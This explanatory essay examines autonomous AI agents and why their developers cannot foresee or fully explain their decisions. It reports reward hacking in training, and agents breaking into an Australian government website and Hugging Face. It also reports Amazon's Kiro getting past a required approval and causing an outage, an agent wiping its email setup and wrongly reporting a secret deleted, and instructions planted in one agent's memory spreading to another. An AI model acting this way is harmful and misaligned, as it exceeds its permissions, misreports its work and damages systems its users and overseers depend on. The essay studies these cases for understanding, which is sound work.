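# Autonomous AI systems and the difficulty of explaining decisions their developers did not foresee

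## What does it mean for an AI system to act autonomously?

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving each one. Such systems now write software, search the web, deal with customers and carry out other tasks on a computer, and some of their actions surprise the companies that built them. A manufacturer can normally explain what a product does by pointing to its design. A tax program, for example, rejects a form because a programmer wrote a rule that rejects it. When nobody designed or expected a decision, the developer has no such rule to point to. Whether the developer can explain the decision another way depends on exactly what the system did by itself, and people use the word "autonomous" to mean several different things.

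### A small example

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, introduces AI agents with the example of booking a holiday. The agent splits a person's request into steps, looks for flights and a room, keeps to a budget and books. Suppose the request is for three nights in Lisbon for under £600, and the agent books a flight to Porto and a train ticket south. Neither the traveller nor anyone at the companies behind the agent mentioned Porto.

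The core of the agent is a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training instead of a programmer entering them. At first, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of existing text. Training by reward comes later and matters most for agents. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program (or a person, or another model) grades each attempt, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer, meaning the company that builds or trains the system, therefore chooses the tasks and the scoring but does not write the behaviour. If the scoring program checked only for a booking confirmation and a total below the limit, a trip on the wrong dates would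 earn full marks. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like this, where a system gains the score without doing the task as its developers intended.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it supplies a goal and tools, here a browser and a payment card, and feeds the result of each action back in. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a loop of gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. For example, the booking agent searches for direct flights, finds that the cheapest would use up most of the budget, tries nearby airports, finds a low fare to Porto, looks up trains and pays. Before an action, the model may write out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, such as that a direct flight leaves too little for the hotel. The surrounding software can store the instructions,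 reasoning, actions and results in a record called the transcript. A travel company that offers the agent on its website is the deployer, and it may have had no part in training the model.

The Porto booking is an unforeseen decision, meaning a particular action that the developer neither specified nor expected. The developer may well have known that its agent would sometimes pick odd routes, but not expected it to pick this route for this traveller on this day.

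### Automation, autonomy and self-government

Automation means that a machine follows fixed rules without a person operating it, and its behaviour is usually easy to explain. A thermostat, for example, switches on the heating when the room falls below a set temperature. If someone asks why the boiler started at three in the morning, the rule and the temperature fully explain it. The Law Commission points out that older "rule-based" AI programs worked the same way. Developers supplied the rules, and the same input gave the same output, which made the programs more predictable.

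A machine-learned credit-scoring system is harder to classify. It calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, using weights set by training rather than by an analyst. Because nobody chose the weights, the bank may be unable to explain why a sound applicant scored badly. But the system always performs this one task and doesn't choose its own steps. A loan officer or a fixed cut-off then determines whether the loan is refused.

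An autonomous system differs from a merely automated one in that it chooses its own steps. A coding agent asked to fix a failing program, for example, may read some files, change one, run the program, read the error message and change another file. Given the same request again, it can take a different path. Because the agent could have chosen differently at every step in a run of several hundred, it raises many more questions of the form "why did it do that?" than a credit score does.

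Philosophers use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in the tradition that runs through Immanuel Kant, an autonomous being gives itself the principles on which it acts. The detour through Porto does not imply autonomy in this sense. An agent can choose every step of a task while other people set the goal and the standard of success, and it can do so whether or not it is conscious. The two senses are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in adults. A person who chooses their own means can generally also say what the means were for.

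### Definitions that disagree

Even the companies that sell AI agents define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by their process, in which the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A system that follows a long fixed script very well could satisfy OpenAI's definition but would not satisfy Anthropic's.

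Legislators have mostly treated autonomy as a matter of degree rather than deciding which systems are autonomous. An expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and adds that such systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs, but omits adaptiveness. The European Union's AI Act also refers to "varying levels of autonomy". None of these definitions sets a minimum level of autonomy, so by their wording a credit score with very little of it still counts as AI. The Law Commission adopts the OECD definition and defines autonomy as the ability to complete objectives with limited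 or no human input, control or oversight.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce defines AI by its autonomy, as "a technology that is autonomous". The Taskforce is a government-supported initiative, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It published its legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, a law firm's summary of the earlier draft, explains that an autonomous entity can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. Three features mark such an entity: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning between them, and limited user control over the output. Mishcon de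 Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement keeps the definition, and SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the same three features from it, along with the Taskforce's view that existing English law can mostly deal with AI harms. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* reports that the Taskforce also considered adaptability, which the OECD treats as a separate property, but left it out because any legal problem it causes would already arise from autonomy.

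An ordinary system can count as autonomous under one of these definitions but not the other. A script that moves files every night without human input or oversight has a good deal of autonomy by the Law Commission's test, but none by the Taskforce's, because its programmer determined every output in advance. The credit score is opaque, hard to predict and largely outside the control of the loan officer who uses it, which is enough to meet the Taskforce's definition. But if the officer reviews every case, a person is involved in every decision, so the score has little autonomy by the Law Commission's test.

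Two of the marks of autonomy on the Taskforce's list, opacity and unpredictability, describe what people can know about a system. If researchers learned to read a model's reasoning completely, the booking agent would no longer be opaque and would lose one of the list's three marks of autonomy, even though it would choose routes as freely as before. The list makes more sense as an inventory of lawyers' concerns, which is roughly what the Taskforce wanted, since it sought a definition that captures the sources of legal uncertainty without depending on any particular technology. For explaining decisions, it is better to use "autonomy" for the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding or approving each one, and "opacity" for people's inability to see how its inputs led to its output. A text from the law school of the University of Queensland adds that a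 system is always autonomous from someone, in this case a human operator.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles and to the car industry's levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts a scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines each level by the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on the system's capability, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only the user's role. In every case, the user requests help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

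| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the request | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | The user controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
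| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user about sources and direction | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | The user can approve or refuse at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent turns the request into a finished report | The user can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

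Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision and separate it from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs all day in the background without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool, has a lot of autonomy but little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The scale shows when a person's reasons can explain a decision. At level 1, the user chose the direction of the research and can be asked why, whereas at level 5 only the agent made that choice. Level 4 is less simple than it looks. If the booking agent had paused before paying, the traveller could have refused Porto, or could have clicked "approve" without reading, a danger that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. Even a careful approver can explain only why they accepted the proposal, not why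 the agent made it.

Other researchers measure something different and also call it autonomy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats autonomy as a "capability boundary", the complexity of the tasks an agent can reliably handle without human help. A strong agent told to ask before every click would score high by this measure and low on Feng's scale. The two ideas are hard to separate in practice, even in the test that Feng and colleagues propose. The test starts the agent without help, adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes a set success rate, and assigns the level from the help it needed. An agent that never consults anyone and fails would then receive a lower level than its behaviour suggests, because the test partly measures skill.

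Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how much autonomy people grant Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures the length of turns, which run from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share passed 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step, as in Feng's level 4, towards observing and redirecting the work when they chose to, a role his scale does not quite provide for.

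These numbers come from one company's data on one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Anthropic also concedes that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. Still, the numbers suggest that use lags behind ability. The testing organisation METR estimated that a Claude model of the period could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, so it can't be compared directly with turn length. But turn length grew steadily across model releases, which fits the idea that autonomy depends on trust and product design as well as on the model's ability.

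### Three ways for a decision to be unknown

Calling a decision "unforeseen" means only that the system's developers did not expect it. They may also have failed to notice it when it happened, or be unable to understand it afterwards, but these failures do not always occur together.

AlphaGo, the program that defeated professional players of the board game Go, is an example of surprise alone. In one match it played a strategy that baffled expert observers, who thought it unwise until the game proved it sound. The Law Commission notes that its developers had not expressly taught it such strategies. But everyone watching saw the move immediately, and good players could soon see what it achieved. Knowing that is not quite the same as knowing why the program selected the move, but it is enough for most purposes at a Go match.

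The Law Commission's hypothetical investment firm has a different problem: no employee checks the messages its AI system sends to investors. The system learns that false statements win more agreements and starts making them. The firm knows that the system is making statements but does not know about any particular one. The reason for the false statements is clear, because the example supplies it.

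In another hypothetical case, a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests injures an infant while cleaning. The family notices immediately, but nobody can tell whether the robot mistook the child for rubbish or worked out that the room would stay cleaner if the child could not dirty it. A fault in perception would need a different repair from a fault in how the robot pursues its goal. The Law Commission attributes such difficulties to the complexity of the models, which leaves even their developers unable to say why a model produced a given output.

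A decision can belong to the last group even if developers expected decisions of that kind. Developers know that language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited such inventions to judges, but this doesn't explain why a model invented a particular case in answer to a particular question. The Porto booking surprised everyone, though the explanation may simply be the fares. The remedies also differ: more testing beforehand might catch unexpected decisions, supervision catches unnoticed ones, and only investigation helps with those people do not understand. Two of the Taskforce's three features, unpredictability and opacity, have counterparts among these groups. Limited control has none, because a user may see exactly what an agent is doing and be unable to stop it.

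### The objection that a human always set it up

One might object that calling these systems autonomous overstates their independence. The traveller set the destination and the budget, the travel company connected the payment card, and the developer trained the model and chose the scoring. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, makes a similar argument in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. He says people hand over the tasks, credentials, tools and access, and much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left.

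Degioanni's argument is right as a warning against treating agents as independent beings. It is also useful in practice, because behind every surprising action are human choices about goals and access that someone can be asked to justify. Whether those choices make anyone to blame for the result is a separate dispute. Some incidents from 2026 support Degioanni. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. It reported that some of the tasks contained setup errors that made the intended objective difficult or impossible to reach.

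But Degioanni accepts that people set the goals and provide the means, and that agents "ultimately decide how they'll get there". On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent with the task of researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website. A person had given it the research task, but by the accounts that Live Science relies on, nobody had set the break-in as an objective or meant to give the agent the access it gained. An error in the setup can explain why an agent met an obstacle, and an unclear instruction can explain why it had a choice, but neither explains why it chose as it did. The instruction "Under £600" left the booking agent free to try another week, a cheaper hotel or a night bus, or to ask the traveller. The people who wrote the instruction, trained the model and connected the card could each give a full and honest account of what they did without explaining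 why the agent picked Porto.

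## Why do developers not know in advance what a system will decide?

The company that trained the booking agent has a complete copy of it, but still could not have looked up in advance that it would pick Porto. This has several causes, and more testing helps with some of them but hardly at all with others.

### Nobody writes the behaviour

A developer starts with an objective, a formula that turns the model's output into a number. In the first stage of training, this number measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment of some existing text. If the next word is "Lisbon" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1. For each of the billions of numbers in the model, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and changes the number slightly in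 the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, a number θ becomes θ − η(∂L/∂θ), where L is the error and η is a small step size that the developer sets. The computer repeats this with new text an enormous number of times.

Training by reward uses the same kind of step, with a formula based on the scoring program's mark. An engineer can read the whole training program and find the lines that load a task, run the model, calculate the mark and adjust the numbers. No line mentions Porto or gives a rule for when to try another airport. If the model tends to try other airports, that tendency lies in numbers that also affect much of its other behavior. An adjustment that improves its emails about refunds may therefore change how it looks for flights, and the developer finds out by running the model.

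Even after the model's numbers are fixed, the same input can produce different outputs. The model gives each possible next fragment a probability, and the surrounding software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats this randomness as a separate reason for unpredictability. Suppose the agent, after seeing the price of a direct flight, checks other airports 3 per cent of the time. A developer who ran the identical request twenty times would have a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) of never seeing it do so. The developer can switch off the random draw, but the agent still reacts to live fares, which can change from hour to hour.

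### The score leaves gaps

People rarely write down everything they want. The scoring program that gave full marks to a trip on the wrong dates would also give full marks to a two-night stay or a booking that the agent cancelled a minute later. The developer can add a check for each of these cases, but only after thinking of the case.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are themselves undesirable. He gives no way of counting paths, so "great majority" is hard to assess. But he is right that a goal stated as an end point does not determine how a system will reach it.

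Training tends to find the gaps because it strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in one attempt out of 1,000, the shortcut earns full marks, and the honest method usually fails. Suppose each round of training also doubles the odds of the shortcut against the honest method. After ten rounds, the odds have grown 1,024-fold, from 1 to 999 to roughly even. After three more, the model uses the shortcut nearly nine times in ten. Real training is much less regular, but the example shows how reward hacking can become a habit even if nobody chose it and the model has no wish to cheat. The problem also occurs in real systems. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI found that its own training had rewarded unwanted behaviour.

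### Situations outnumber tests

An agent that chooses among ten options at each of 50 steps can follow 10⁵⁰ different courses of action. A computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the universe began would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶. Many courses differ only in minor ways, such as which of two fare pages the agent opens first, so developers do not need to test them all. They test a sample instead, and must then judge how much a sample without failures shows about the untested courses.

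Let p be the unknown probability that the agent fails at a task, and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent of each other, the probability that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, and by convention they put the limit at a probability of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

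p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a system that passes 10,000 tests without a single failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which at a million tasks a day means 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean tests. The Law Commission's household robot injured an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests, which is consistent with this arithmetic because even a very rare failure will happen to somebody if a company sells enough robots.

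The calculation also assumes that use resembles the tests, which is its weaker assumption. Tests that a developer ran in March can't include a rail strike in August. If a failure occurs only during rail strikes, even ten million tests without a strike won't reveal it. The tally also depends on accurate marking, since an agent that books the wrong dates but passes the check is counted as a success.

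An agent's behavior also depends on how the deployer sets it up. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied reported incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between the points where a person is involved. Safety benchmarks generally hold the user's role fixed, so they miss this. In one of the incidents, in 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, got past a required approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A test of how well the model fixes bugs would have revealed little about that risk, because it depended on the access the agent had in that deployment.

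### Agents meet other agents

A developer can test an agent alone and still not know what will happen when another company's agent writes to it. Each agent's output becomes part of the other's input. If each has ten plausible replies at every turn, one exchange, with one message from each agent, has 100 possible versions, and five exchanges have 10¹⁰.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated virtual computer with lasting storage, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes deliberately trying to break them. The team found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote eleven case studies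 of failures.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its whole local email setup, with the researcher's approval but not the owner's. It lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner then found the email still in the online mailbox. Shapira and colleagues compare this to specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective but violates their intent. The comparison is loose, because Ash did not meet even the literal request to delete the email.

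Other cases needed two agents. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages, and began by asking how agents coordinate. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. On another occasion, Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. More seriously, an outsider planted lasting instructions in one agent's memory, and that agent passed them to another without any prompting, which spread the weakness to both.

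The agents could also rewrite their own instruction files and memory, so by the second week an agent might no longer be following the instructions it started with. The team upgraded the software around the agents midway through the study. One agent's replies on politically sensitive topics, such as a Hong Kong court case, repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to the company that supplies the model. Anyone who builds an agent on another company's model takes on such behaviour without choosing it, and perhaps without knowing about it.

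The study doesn't show how common these failures are. The researchers were trying to cause them, and they say that they aimed to establish that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate rates. One failure is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, but by the rule of three, it takes many clean tests to establish even a modest degree of safety. The agents also resisted several attempts at manipulation. One refused to forge an email sender's address despite repeated persuasion. Another warned a fellow agent that a researcher's requests looked suspicious, and the agent it warned then became more cautious. Nobody had instructed them to share warnings, so this welcome behavior was also unforeseen. The researchers were also surprised by how little the agents did unprompted. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents mostly asked people for detailed instructions, though faults in the scheduling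 software may explain part of this.

### Is prediction impossible in principle?

The obstacles so far are practical, but some writers argue that nobody can predict a sufficiently capable system, however much testing they do. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge ran into a version of this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

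The essay *Vingean uncertainty* applies the idea to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play the same moves and so play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its every move. Yampolskiy turns this into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, the person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

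There is a weak step in the proof that predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess as well as it does. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, asks whether someone could do all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand. Given enough lifetimes, they could, and they would then know its moves without being any good at chess. So the proof holds only if "predict" means working out the answer by one's own judgement rather than by carrying out the program's steps. This is still a problem for a developer who wants to know a system's decisions in advance, but it doesn't show that the moves are unknowable.

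The argument is also narrower than it seems. Its conclusion is only that a person can't predict all of the system's decisions, and a mediocre chess player can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a piece. It also applies only where the system is better than the person. The booking agent need not be better than a travel agent at anything, so the argument doesn't explain the Porto case. Yampolskiy himself quotes the observation that a system less competent than a person can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

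The usual historical example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, the program used one network to narrow down the moves to consider and another to estimate the probability that a position would lead to a win. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, put the chance of a human playing its 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. This figure, which is often misread, measures how unusual the move was for a human player, not how well AlphaGo's developers could have predicted it. Google gives the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match.

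An observer can predict a result without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. For this he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and is able to get him there. One reader of the essay objected that this is unremarkable because a thermostat works the same way, and anyone can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on.

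Developers often don't know one of the two things that Yudkowsky requires, the system's goal and its ability. AlphaGo's makers knew that it chose moves for their chance of winning, but not how strong it would prove against Lee, and Google admits that the final score of 4–1 surprised them too. With AI agents, the goal is often uncertain. If training has rewarded a shortcut, the developer may be confident about the agent's ability but wrong about its goal.

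*Vingean uncertainty* also explains why a surprising move from a skilled player differs from noise. It describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a spectator writes down how likely each of Deep Blue's possible moves seems, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator is exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than the one the spectator had in mind, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A developer who sees the agent buy a ticket to Porto may not know whether it found an ingenious saving or misread the fares.

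Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, comes from the theory of computation and doesn't depend on intelligence. As Yampolskiy states it, no effective method can decide whether a program will exhibit a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program would ever book a trip to Porto. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P without access to the booking site and then, if P finishes, books the trip. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

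The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, or a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". An agent whose software stops it after 50 steps always finishes, so in principle someone could determine what it might do by checking all 10⁵⁰ courses of action. The real obstacle for such an agent is that there are too many to check in practice, rather than the theorem.

Developers can therefore know limits on what a system will do without knowing what it will do within them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice playing a modern chess program, who can't imagine every move it might make but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In the same way, if the bank refuses any payment above £600 on the booking agent's card, the developer knows that no single payment on it will exceed £600, whatever route the agent picks. This knowledge is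 only as reliable as the bank's software, though that software is far simpler than the model. Agents have got past restrictions before, as the break-in at the Australian government website shows. A payment limit also doesn't stop the agent from booking a trip on the wrong dates.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is fairly close to this view. He thinks that unpredictability rules out AI that is 100 per cent safe, but that people can predict enough about the systems they design to make those systems safer. He cites work on physical processes that nobody can predict in full detail without working through every step, but that become predictable when described in less detail.

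### Foreseeing a kind and foreseeing an instance

A developer can expect a kind of behaviour, such as booking the wrong dates, without foreseeing any particular instance of it. Suppose a booking agent gets the dates wrong in one task out of 10,000, independently each time. At a million tasks a day, about 100 customers a day will receive the wrong dates, and on 19 days out of 20 the number will be roughly between 80 and 120. The developer can forecast this number quite accurately but can't predict which customers will be affected.

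The study of incidents by Wang and colleagues suggests that interactions between people and agents may break down in fairly few ways. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of breakdown. All 12 occurred both when users took part at every step and when the agent took the lead, although greater autonomy changed the form of each. As a check, the researchers reviewed a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over. They found 23 incidents that belonged in the study, and all of them fit existing categories.

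This is decent evidence that new incidents often repeat old patterns, but the 23 extra incidents came from the same two databases, which hold only reported cases. The researchers also drew up the categories after the events, and some are broad. One of them, boundary violation, covers any case in which an agent reached or acted beyond what its users understood they had delegated, so it will fit many unexpected incidents without helping anyone predict them.

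Foreseeing a kind of failure doesn't explain a particular instance of it, as the invented court cases showed, but it does let people take precautions if the kind is narrow enough. For the same reason, the description of the harm matters in the legal test of foreseeability, which asks whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of that kind. The warning "The agent may exceed its instructions" is true of nearly every agent and does little to help an engineer choose a precaution. "An agent that lacks a tool for deleting one email may delete far more" would have given Ash's owner a reason to add the tool or keep a backup.

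## What would count as explaining a decision nobody foresaw?

A developer who did not foresee a decision may still be able to explain it afterwards. Nobody expected the agent Ash to wipe its email setup, for example, but its lack of a tool for deleting a single email largely explains why it did. The developer usually can't, however, give the explanation that manufacturers normally give, that the product did this because they built it to.

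### Why the usual explanation fails

"We built it to do that" is a good explanation when the builder had a purpose that covers the act. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes this idea more exact in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which describes three ways to predict and explain what a thing does. From the physical stance, a person reasons from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the person ignores the make-up and assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, the person treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have, and expects it to act on them. People usually play against a chess computer this way, by asking what a sensible player who wanted to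 win would do next.

The design stance works well for the tax program because the purpose of the programmer's rule covers every form the program rejects under it. The booking agent's developer also had a purpose, to arrange trips within customers' budgets, and the trip through Porto fits it. But the night bus and the cheaper hotel fit it too, so it can't explain why the agent picked Porto. A developer can always describe its purpose broadly enough to cover whatever the agent did. For example, "We built it to complete tasks" covers nearly everything an agent will do. But the explanation becomes less informative as the description gets broader.

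When a designed object misbehaves, Dennett advises dropping to the physical stance and looking for the fault. A silent alarm clock may have a flat battery. But the booking agent may have no fault to find. That leaves the intentional stance, which explains an act by goals and beliefs. On this account, the agent's goal was to stay under £600, the direct flight looked too expensive, and Porto was cheaper. People often explain agents this way and are often right. But someone can think up a goal and a belief that would make almost any act sensible. If the agent had booked a suite for £900, an observer could suppose that it put comfort first or that it misread the limit. Only evidence from outside the act can show which goal and belief, if any, influenced the decision.

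Dennett also applies the design stance to hearts and wings, which natural selection shaped without anyone intending it. Training can shape an agent's habits in a similar way. If trying other airports often scored well in training, the agent may have the habit for that reason, even if no employee intended it. This looks like a design explanation. The developer can investigate whether it is true, but can't offer it as the developer's own reason for the booking.

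### Four kinds of explanation

When no design purpose accounts for a decision, a developer can still look for an explanation in the system's reasons, the circumstances, or the model's internal mechanisms or training history.

| Kind | A possible explanation of the Porto booking | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's reasons | The agent compared total prices, and Porto with a train was the cheapest trip it found | Reasoning text, and a second run in which a cheap direct flight changes the booking |
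| The circumstances | Direct fares were high that afternoon, and the request did not rule out other airports | The stored fares, instructions and tool settings |
| The internal mechanism | A pattern of activity in the model represented the low fare and made the choice more likely | Measurements inside the model, and a change in the booking when an engineer alters the pattern |
| The training history | Trips through a second airport had often earned full marks | The training tasks and scores, and a comparison with a model that never saw those tasks |

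All four explanations of the Porto trip could be true at once. They also overlap, since a high fare is a circumstance that also becomes one of the agent's reasons when it affects what the agent does. The explanations differ mostly in what people can do with them. A traveller who learns about the fares can decide whether the trip was sensible, while an engineer who wants to remove the habit may need to know about the training.

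The mechanism causes the most confusion, because in one sense developers already have it. They could print every multiplication the computer performed before it bought the ticket, but the list would be useless, even though it was accurate. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, observes that engineers can know software down to the last bit, yet the systems are so complex, and the teams so large, that no single person can comprehend the whole. He calls this opacity. An explanation from the mechanism therefore has to pick out a few features that matter.

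### Why Porto rather than a night bus?

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. The computer scientist Tim Miller made this point central to his 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. He also found that people expect one or two selected causes rather than the complete set. The traveller might ask why the agent chose Porto rather than a direct flight, and the answer is the fare. If the question is why the agent chose Porto rather than asking first, the fare doesn't answer it, and the traveller would need to hear about the agent's instructions or its training.

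Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how much a comparison can shorten an answer. A BDI agent is a program whose programmers give it explicit beliefs, desires and plans. In Winikoff's example, the agent wants coffee and can get it from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent takes its own. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

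- the agent wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

The method drops anything that the two options have in common. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation keeps only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. When someone doesn't state the alternative, the program checks every possible one and keeps each part of the explanation that helps answer at least one of the comparisons.

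These answers are trustworthy because the program reads them from the same plans that it used to act. A language model has no such list of plans, so its developer has to investigate to answer a contrastive question about what the agent did, such as "Why Porto rather than a direct flight?" One way is to ask what Winikoff classes separately as a hypothetical question, about something the agent did not do, such as "What would it have booked if the direct flight had cost £80?" If a second run with that fare produces a direct booking, the result supports the explanation that the agent chose Porto because of the fare.

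In a 2017 paper on European data-protection law, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished between explaining how a system functions and explaining a specific decision. The first describes the system's general logic, such as the criteria it uses. The second gives the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, so it is possible only after the decision has been made. A travel company could truthfully tell its customers that the agent searches for fares, compares totals and stays within budget. That would have been just as true if the agent had booked the night bus, so it can't answer the traveller's question.

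Some explanations fall in between. Finale Doshi-Velez, a Harvard computer scientist interviewed by Communications of the ACM in 2018, describes "local" explanations, which cover a medical system's decisions about patients with similar conditions but not its other behaviour. For the booking agent, a local explanation might be that it tries other airports whenever a direct flight would cost more than half the budget. This explains a kind of decision, so it explains the Porto booking only if that booking fits the pattern.

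### Does "unpredictable" mean "inexplicable"?

It is tempting to conclude that if nobody could predict a decision, nobody can explain it. The best-known support for a link between the two comes from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same structure. On their account, an explanation is an argument with two kinds of premise:

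L₁, …, Lₘ (general laws)
C₁, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
therefore E (a description of the event)

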